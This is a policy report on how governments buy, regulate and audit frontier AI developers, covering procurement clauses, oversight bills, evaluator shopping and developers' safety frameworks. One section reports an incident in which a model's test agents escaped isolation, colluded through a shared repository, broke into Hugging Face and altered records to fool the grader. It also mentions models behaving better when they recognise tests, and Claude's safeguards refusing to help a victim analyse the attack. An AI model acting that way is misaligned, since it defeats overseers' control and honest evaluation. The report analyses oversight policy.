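A government with many suppliers can also look for the one that sets the fewest limits. As with private customers, if one capable developer agrees to support mass surveillance, the others' refusals become largely ineffective. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* covers a brief by 17 former officials who fear this effect. They argue that no developer can keep a promise about safe use if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation.

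Supporters of the Pentagon think a military should be able to shop around in this way. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty where the military can least tolerate it. Elected officials and the laws they pass also have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how an army fights.

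That argument is strongest where the law already gives a clear answer, and weaker for mass surveillance. An agency might lawfully buy location records, read public posts and collect camera footage, but until recently it lacked the staff to combine them into a file on every citizen. AI could do that without any change in the law. "Any lawful use" would then permit something that legislators never considered. Congress could forbid it for every supplier at once, which would also keep the government from looking for a more willing one.

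### If Anthropic had been the only source

A buyer's choice depends on how much value it loses to the limits, how good the alternative is and how much switching would cost. Suppose Claude without limits would be worth $100 million a year to a military. The two limits rule out uses worth $10 million a year, so Claude with limits is worth $90 million a year. A rival's model without limits is worth $95 million a year, but switching to it would cost a one-time $20 million.

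- **One year:** staying is worth $90 million and switching $95 million − $20 million = $75 million.
- **Five years:** staying is worth $450 million and switching 5 × $95 million − $20 million = $455 million.
- **No rival:** staying is worth $90 million a year and leaving is worth nothing.

The military can refuse Anthropic's two limits if it has a rival supplier available and plans far enough ahead. If there were no rival, refusing the limits would cost the military nine times as much as accepting them. In that case, Anthropic could probably have kept both limits and charged more, and its offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier would have been worthless.

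But the military would also have had more reason to use force against a sole supplier. Hegseth's second threat, to use the Defense Production Act, is the one that suits this case, because the military would take the product instead of rejecting it. In the example, forcing Anthropic to comply would gain the military up to $10 million a year from uses Anthropic forbids, and far more if Anthropic threatened to withdraw Claude altogether. The government could also have funded a competitor, though that would take years. Anthropic could have gone to court or stopped developing new versions for the military, but it couldn't easily have taken back a model already running on the Pentagon's own systems.

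A sole supplier has more power to set limits but is also a more attractive target for a takeover. When a government can buy from several suppliers, a developer can usually refuse it and survive, but the refusal is less likely to change what the government does.

### A standard clause for government contracts

GSA nearly made the Pentagon's demand a standard contract term for much of the government. It released a draft clause on March 6, a week after the ban, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of its developer's discretionary policies.

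The draft did not require a developer to retrain its model. A developer could therefore have kept refusals trained into Claude or ChatGPT, but would presumably have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. An agency and a company could also have agreed to change the license for a particular order. The default still mattered, because a developer that wanted limits would have had to negotiate them for each order.

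Other parts of the draft would have helped agencies change suppliers. Companies would have had to use open data formats and let agencies export their files and conversation histories in a form another system could read. Before a major change, they would also have had to make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days. But the draft banned foreign AI, including foreign components, which would have reduced the number of suppliers.

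GSA published a revision on June 17, held a public session on it in July and took comments until August 3. The revision dropped the "any lawful" license. The government could use a model only for the purposes and work described in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to use American models as much as possible.

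PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but wanted clearer scope and more time to comply. Many other objections were about who would be responsible for a model someone else had built. Nvidia warned that the revision would in effect exclude open models, because their publishers have no dealings with the government and couldn't meet the requirements. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

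Civil liberties groups worried about a requirement for "unbiased AI principles", which came from a presidential order against "woke" AI. An official who disliked a model's answers about climate or race might have called them biased and threatened the contract. With several developers competing for the same sale, the developer most willing to change its model's answers could have had an advantage.

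GSA issued the clause on September 28, and it took effect for new GSA contracts on October 19. It isn't yet a permanent regulation. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's existing rules that lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

The issued clause mostly drops the language on unbiased AI and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks officials could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but have less room to do so than under the drafts. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions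 clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes an industry group that fears some terms will keep technology companies out of the government market.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists the changes to intellectual property terms since June, and they don't include a return of the "any lawful" license. The GSA clause does override conflicting terms of service, so a developer can't rely on its standard terms to train on government data that the clause protects. This power is much narrower than the first draft's ban on refusals. Hegseth's order still makes "any lawful use" the rule for the Pentagon, so a developer can keep limits in a civilian contract that it would have to give up in a military one.

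The clause also affects which models count as substitutes. Contractors don't have to apply its foreign-control requirements to fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data along with the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. An agency that wants to run its own model may therefore have to rule out Chinese open-weight models and use American ones, which lag further behind.

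### Do several suppliers make a government resilient?

The February ban on Anthropic was an unplanned test of how quickly agencies could replace a developer. Agencies switched off a chatbot within days, but on March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to identify what depended on Claude and what might replace it. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and trade associations described contractors reengineering what they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

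A government that switches developers has to repeat its security reviews, on top of the switching costs that private companies also face. A contract with a second developer is therefore most useful if the agency has already tested that developer's model and connected it to its systems. Suppose keeping the second model ready costs $5 million a year, and the agency has a 10% chance each year of losing its main supplier. If finding a replacement from scratch would cause $60 million in disruption, the expected loss is $6 million a year, so the second model is worth the money. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is only $3 million, so the second model isn't worth the money unless the agency can also use it to negotiate savings of at least $2 million a year.

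Contracts with several developers give a government less protection when the developers share infrastructure. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and three cloud companies hold most of the cloud market. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from a shared cloud, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. An agency that wants a real backup needs to ask where each model runs as well as who made it.

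Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening test. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

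Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A government that buys only the best models is therefore less able to rely on them to catch each other's mistakes.

Suppose a benefits office has one model decide claims and a second check them, with four possible decisions for each claim. Both models are wrong 10% of the time, and a person looks at a claim only if they disagree. If their errors are unrelated, the share of claims on which both make the same mistake is

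0.10 × 0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33%.

If the second model instead fails on half of the claims that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong decision 60% of the time, the share is

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%.

In an office that handles 100,000 claims, 3,000 wrong decisions would pass the check instead of about 330. The one-half figure is invented, and benefit claims differ from leaderboard questions. Some of the agreement Kim and colleagues found may also come from test questions whose official answers are wrong. Even so, an office should measure how often its own models fail together before it relies on one to check another.

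Similar problems may affect work that has no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models gave very similar responses to open-ended requests. A ministry that asks three models for ways to reduce traffic may get nearly the same ideas from all three. Having several suppliers would still protect the ministry if one went bankrupt or withdrew its model, but it would get more independent advice by also asking people.

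### How Britain buys

The British government has used models from several developers without negotiating a large agreement with any of them. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government paid for what it used through its existing cloud contracts and could swap one model for another as the models improved. It has also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, but these aren't legally binding.

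This approach makes it easy to try a new model and avoids the jump from a $1 offer to a real price. But unlike GSA, Britain doesn't combine its demand to bargain for a discount, and its access depends on its cloud contracts. A British department buying small amounts through a cloud company also has little chance to negotiate special terms, so it is more likely to accept a developer's usage policy than to dispute it.

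Britain also has less power over its suppliers than the United States does. The three developers whose models Humphrey uses are all American, so a broader version of the export order that shut off Fable 5 could have cut Britain off from all three.

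## How can a regulator oversee several frontier developers at once?

With several developers near the frontier, a regulator has more models to check, but it can also compare companies with each other. Most of the leading US proposals would let developers release models without permission, have outsiders check the largest developers, and give the government some way to stop a model that threatened a catastrophe. None of these proposals is law. As of December 2026, federal oversight is still mostly voluntary, and the binding US rules come from a few states.

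### From licensing to disclosure

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked the Senate that year for regulatory control over model development and for a testing and auditing system, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

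A government license puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must satisfy officials before anyone can use the model. But in 2023 officials would have had little idea what to test for. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported disclosure rules first because it feared early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

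California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Later laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) dropped the shutdown requirement and concentrated on safety plans and incident reports. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from the California and New York bills before passing them, but Illinois kept the audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, finds broad agreement that developers should publish safety plans, but much less agreement on which developers should have to.

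Anthropic's Mythos model revived federal interest in oversight in the spring of 2026. The White House considered requiring a review before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary program. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The September accord between President Trump and the heads of the leading companies calls for internal and external auditors but is also voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

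### Whom should the rules cover?

Ideally, rules would cover every model that could do great harm and no others. A regulator can't tell which models those are without testing them, so most proposals rely on computing power, revenue and research spending instead. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, because a developer already knows roughly how much computing the run will take. A revenue threshold may not apply until a model has been on sale for months.

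The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they do.
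- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed outside evaluator must also judge whether their precautions are good enough.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a single tier in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would fall into it by training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, provided that its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion.

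Take five invented developers, each with the same revenue and spending every year for three years. All their revenue comes from AI.

| Developer | Operations used in training | Revenue per year | AI spending per year | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | $20 billion | Very large | Covered |
| B | 3 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion | $5 billion | Large | Covered |
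| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | $10 million | $1.5 billion | Lowest tier | Covered |
| D | 5 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | $800 million | Not covered | Covered |
| E | 2 × 10²⁵ | $100 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Only A would need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act, while four of the five would need an outside evaluator under Anthropic's framework. Much of the difference arises because the Act requires a developer to meet both a spending and a revenue threshold, while the framework requires only one or the other. B has spent $15 billion in three years, enough for the Act's top tier, but its revenue of $3 billion is too low. C misses the middle tier for the same reason. A developer can build a dangerous model before it has many customers, so it seems a mistake to let low revenue keep a high-spending developer out of a tier.

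D trains efficiently, so the FRONTIER Act does not cover it. Neither set of rules covers E, even if its model is as good as A's at designing viruses. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The European Union's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the office's compute threshold.

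Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce official who would run the system could raise the computing thresholds but never lower them, a flaw that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year. Two years later, a developer could produce the same skill with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends letting officials replace a measure altogether, as well as change the threshold.

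Compute can also be hard to measure from outside. CSIS cites an Epoch AI tally from May 2026 that lists only three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from OpenAI or xAI, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic and Google were among the leaders by then, so the tally probably reflects how little some developers publish about their training. A regulator using this threshold would have to require developers to report their compute.

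### When could the government stop a model?

Amodei's essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they carry passengers. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected to this approach, warning of long queues of models awaiting approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

The risk of a queue depends on staffing. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and an agency can review four at a time, and each review takes two months. The agency receives 30 requests a year but finishes only 24 reviews. After a year, six models are waiting, and the next one submitted will wait about three months for its review to begin. When the lead changes every few months, a developer could lose first place during that wait. A quarter more reviewers would let the agency keep up.

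The FRONTIER Act avoids the queue by letting developers release models without approval. Large developers would have to register, but that means filing details of their ownership and paying a fee, not passing a test. The government could act later, in these steps:

1. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
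2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A decision must follow within 30 days.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court.

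Until the final order is issued, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. If the provisional order covered everything developer A sells, A would lose about $4.9 billion in revenue over 45 days. The fine for ignoring an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, less than a tenth of A's daily revenue. Prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations would probably deter A's executives more than the fine.

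Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft bill, which would make it harder to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt one. The harm would have to be as large as the FRONTIER Act requires, be foreseeable in the near term, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

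The comparison with aircraft doesn't fit this draft well. An aircraft maker needs approval before its plane can carry passengers, but under the draft a developer could release its model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, after the Fable 5 shutdown and its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's June framework also describes a compromise for emergencies, in which the government could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would end if a court didn't uphold it within a set period. That would allow a fast response without leaving the final decision to one official.

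The FRONTIER Act would protect against arbitrary orders differently, by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the Fable 5 shutdown might then be illegal, although the government could try to justify it on other grounds.

Neither approach works well for open-weight models, since an order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a major change that requires a new report but not permission. The case for requiring a government license before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and much weaker for models that their developers can switch off.

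Senate negotiators have discussed a third design, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts would have a role in blocking unsafe models. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have, and it wasn't clear what would count as "reasonable". The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

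| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Senate proposal | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Licensed evaluators for the largest; other outside auditors for the middle tier too | Outside evaluators registered with the government | Government auditors | Outside auditors in Illinois only |
| How to stop a model | Order from the Commerce Secretary | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Undecided, with a role for federal courts | No shutdown requirement |
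| Effect on state laws | Overrides overlapping safety rules | Overrides some | Overrides some | None |

Other bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a new federal agency.

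*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), which quotes negotiators from both parties, reports that the talks had stalled by late September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, by 56–44 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. But Trump has said that existing powers are enough, and the Associated Press reported on December 4 that lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups want Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

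### Who does the testing?

Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but a new agency may struggle to hire enough of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* favors licensed private evaluators because they have more expertise and capacity, and compete with each other.

The number of developers affects the cost less than one might expect. Suppose it costs $20 million a year to build and update a good set of tests, and $3 million to run them on one developer's models. Testing a sole leader costs $23 million. Testing five developers with the same tests costs

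$20 million + 5 × $3 million = **$35 million**,

or $7 million each. If each developer has a different evaluator with its own tests, however, the total is 5 × $23 million = $115 million. Different tests may find different faults, so some duplication is useful, but paying five times for similar tests would be wasteful.

The FRONTIER Act leans toward duplication because each company that applies to be an evaluator would propose its own benchmarks and methods. The Commerce Department would decide whether they are adequate, and would have 180 days to write the rules for this process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about OpenAI's published plan, which gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk or who would be qualified to do it.

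Developers might also look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose five evaluators have licenses. Four of them would find a serious problem 80% of the time, and the fifth only 20% of the time. If every developer hires the fifth, evaluators find 20% of serious problems. If a regulator assigns evaluators at random, the figure is

(4 × 80% + 20%) / 5 = **68%**.

Rivalry makes this problem worse, because a developer with a strict evaluator may fall behind competitors with more lenient ones. But an evaluator with five clients that pay equally gets a fifth of its income from each, so it risks less income by upsetting one than an evaluator that works for a sole leading developer.

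Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The FRONTIER Act lets very large developers choose among licensed evaluators but forbids conflicts of interest. An evaluator would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. But people harmed by a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Random assignment would be a simple improvement and would work better with several developers than with one.

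Some critics doubt that the existing evaluators are independent enough. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The article also notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The Accenture contract is the more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic is paying its own evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence that it isn't lenient. A common fund would address both worries if every developer paid into it and a regulator chose the evaluators.

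### What comparison adds

A regulator that oversees one company often can't tell whether poor results are unavoidable. If there are several similar companies, the regulator can compare them, as the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed in his 1985 theory of yardstick competition. Suppose three local water companies each spend $10 to supply a household, and a regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the other two. If one company cuts its cost to $8, it can still charge $10 and keep the $2 difference. If the regulator had based the price on the company's own costs, the company would have gained nothing by cutting them.

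A similar comparison could work for safety. Suppose a regulator tests how often agents from five developers break out of a closed test environment, and the rates are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%. Because the first four average 2%, the regulator can ask what they do differently and set a deadline for the last developer to match them. If the last developer were the only one, it could plausibly argue that 12% was the best anyone could do.

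A regulator can oversee several developers at once only if their models take the same tests, enough times to compare the results. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack gave each model ten attempts, which was too few to rank Mythos and GPT-5.5. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 1,100 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% failure rate and a 4% one. Models might also behave better when they recognize a test.

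Comparing developers with each other can't show whether the whole industry is safe enough. If all five developers had failure rates between 10% and 12%, each would look normal, so a regulator also needs an absolute limit.

Rivals also affect how a regulator should weigh a model's benefits. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new model with $100 billion in benefits and $40 billion in expected harm (the probability of a catastrophe times the damage) would pass. But if a rival's much safer model already provides $90 billion of the same benefits, releasing the new one adds only $10 billion in benefits for $40 billion in expected harm. The bill doesn't specify which calculation to use. With several developers near the frontier, the second usually makes more sense, because society gives up little by waiting for a safer version.

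Comparing models can also protect developers. Anthropic's framework suggests holding all equally capable models to the same standards and letting a developer challenge unequal treatment in court. If officials stopped one company's model for a fault they had tolerated in a rival's, the company could use the rival's test results as evidence of favoritism, which it couldn't do if it were the sole leader.

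### Why safety cases suit a small industry

Some precautions are too different to compare with a single test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require safety cases for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants.

Three developers might all want to show that their models won't help anyone build a biological weapon. One argues that its model lacks the knowledge, so it needs to show test results. Another argues that its filters block dangerous answers, so it has to let experts attack them. The third argues that it sells only to vetted laboratories, so it must prove that it checks its customers. A single checklist might require all three to install the same filter, even where it would add little protection.

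Judging safety cases takes a lot of skilled work, so this approach suits an industry with few companies. If each case takes an expert team 2,000 hours, five developers that each release four major models a year would create 40,000 hours of work, enough for about 25 full-time reviewers. At the same rate, 500 developers would require 2,500 reviewers, and a standard checklist would make more sense. Detailed rules are also not worth the effort of writing when they apply to only a handful of companies that change their methods every few months.

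The US proposals contain parts of this approach. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report every six months, with enough reasoning for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. The Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, which a safety case could provide.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the argument and selects the evidence. A reviewer who reads only one company's case may not notice what is missing. With several developers, the reviewer can compare cases and see when one omits a danger that another covers. The tailored arguments work best alongside a few common tests, which let the regulator compare companies on the most important risks.

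### Should one developer's incident bring duties for all?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. The model's agents were supposed to work in isolation but began to communicate through a software repository shared by their test environments. Together they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They also tried to fool the automated grader by altering records of their actions, as The American Conservative recounts. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

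OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks. According to Kahn, some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while the company tightened its test environments and monitored its models' reasoning more closely. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes several bills that members of Congress proposed, including one on standards for tracking and controlling AI agents.

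Whether rivals should have new duties depends on whether they are likely to have the same problem. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the industry's usual way of isolating agents is weak. If it is weak, each developer has a 30% chance of a breakout in a year, and if it is sound, only 2%. After one breakout, the probability that the method is weak rises to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ **79%**.

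The chance of a breakout that year rises from about 8% to 24% for each of the other developers, although none of them has changed anything. If OpenAI had instead made a mistake that no other developer could have made, a regulator would learn little about its rivals from the incident.

When a part proves faulty, aviation regulators order inspections of every aircraft that has it. An AI regulator could similarly order every developer to check within days whether its agents can reach each other through shared software. That would cost much less than a general pause, and officials could extend the order if the checks found more problems. The regulator would also pass on the warning itself, so competitors would not have to exchange the details directly and risk raising antitrust questions.

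The proposals differ on whether a developer would have to report such an incident to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours. Anthropic's framework, published in June, a month before the break-in, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The altered records might qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but only if they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer would then have 15 days to report. The incident led to several bills in Congress, but it might not have been reportable under Anthropic's June framework.

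The FRONTIER Act does less to warn other developers. It requires a yearly report to Congress that combines anonymized information about incidents, but the reports would start in 2028 and be far too slow. The Commerce Department could also order extra assessments of very large developers to track changes in risk after an incident. The text doesn't seem to limit this power to the developer that had the incident. In the invented market, though, it would reach only developer A, even if B and C used the same test environment.

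A rule that applies to every developer can also make defense harder. Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face from using it to analyze the attack, so the company used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. If lawmakers had then required all models to refuse such requests, the next victim might have had no good tool. Rules on how developers isolate and monitor their own agents address the cause of the break-in without that side effect.

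### Would the rules protect the leaders from competition?

Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants strict rules because it can afford to follow them and smaller competitors can't. The American Conservative adds that a slower pace would help the leaders save money without fear of being overtaken. Industry critics also objected to the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

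Fixed costs do hurt small companies more. Suppose audits, reports and security reviews cost every developer $30 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.06% |
| $5 billion | 0.6% |
| $500 million | 6% |
| $50 million | 60% |

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors, mainly by exempting companies below a certain size. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer in the last row would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The proposed revenue cutoff has also risen. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave about $100 million as an example, a fifth of the current figure.

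Kahn defends regulation by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is only partly helpful, because frontier AI development costs billions of dollars and opening a restaurant doesn't. But that expense is also a reason to think compliance costs matter less than critics fear. Audits would cost Developer C $30 million, which is three times its revenue but only 2% of the $1.5 billion it already spends on AI. Investors willing to fund its computing power could probably fund the audits too.

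The exemption helps less as companies approach the threshold. A developer with $500 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $50 million, so the $30 million cost would take more than half its profit, giving it good reason to keep its revenue just below the threshold. A lobbyist for Anthropic told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup earning that much, but the reporter noted that a handful of promising ones arguably could soon. The FRONTIER Act spreads out the burden through tiers, with the most expensive duties applying only after a developer passes $5 billion in revenue over three years.

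Small developers may also face costs that the law doesn't impose on them. Baker Botts advises businesses to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers, and expects these practices to shape future contracts. If a bank demands the same audit from every supplier, an exempt startup will have to buy one or lose the sale. The audit could also help the startup, since the bank may have no other reason to trust an unfamiliar company.

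Delay could be worse than the direct cost of a review. If a review takes three months, a company with many models can keep selling the others, while a startup with one model may run out of money. The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring a license before release than against auditing companies that already sell their models.

Size exemptions also leave a safety gap. If rules slow the leaders and exempt everyone else, smaller developers can catch up, and one of them may reach a dangerous capability with nobody checking its work. A short government test could narrow the gap. Any model that performed as well as the leaders' models on dangerous tasks would come under the full rules, whatever its developer's size. Developer E would lose its exemption if its model could design viruses as well as A's, while a small developer with a harmless model would keep it. Fees from the largest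 developers could pay for the test. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

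## What becomes of a developer's own safety commitments when rivals are close?

OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. Both companies have since slowed down voluntarily, but only for weeks at a time. A long pause by one developer would probably reduce the danger much less than a common rule, and that developer could lose its place at the frontier.

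### What the frameworks promise

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out what it will do as its models become able to cause great harm. It lists dangerous abilities and the precautions required for each.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it significantly adds to an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

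Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer protect its model weights at about level 4 on RAND's security scale. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security but doesn't guarantee that it will reach that level.

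The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in September 2025, covers new kinds of risk (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track.

### If a rival is less careful

If a rival releases a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and its filters are easy to get around, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. Anthropic has no clause about lowering safeguards, but it may justify going ahead with a model partly by citing the risks that other developers' models already pose.

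| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may do | Require weaker safeguards in the affected area | Continue training or release despite high industry-wide risk |
| What it must establish | The rival has acted, and weaker safeguards won't meaningfully raise overall risk | How its models and precautions compare with rivals', and what benefits justify continuing |
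| Remaining limit | Safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's | The board and a separate oversight trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| What the public learns | That OpenAI has made the adjustment | The reasoning, in a risk report with some redactions |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company published it. Its conditions make it narrower than the announcement's summary, "we may adjust our requirements", might suggest. But OpenAI's safety advisers also consider rivals' releases whenever they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

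Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

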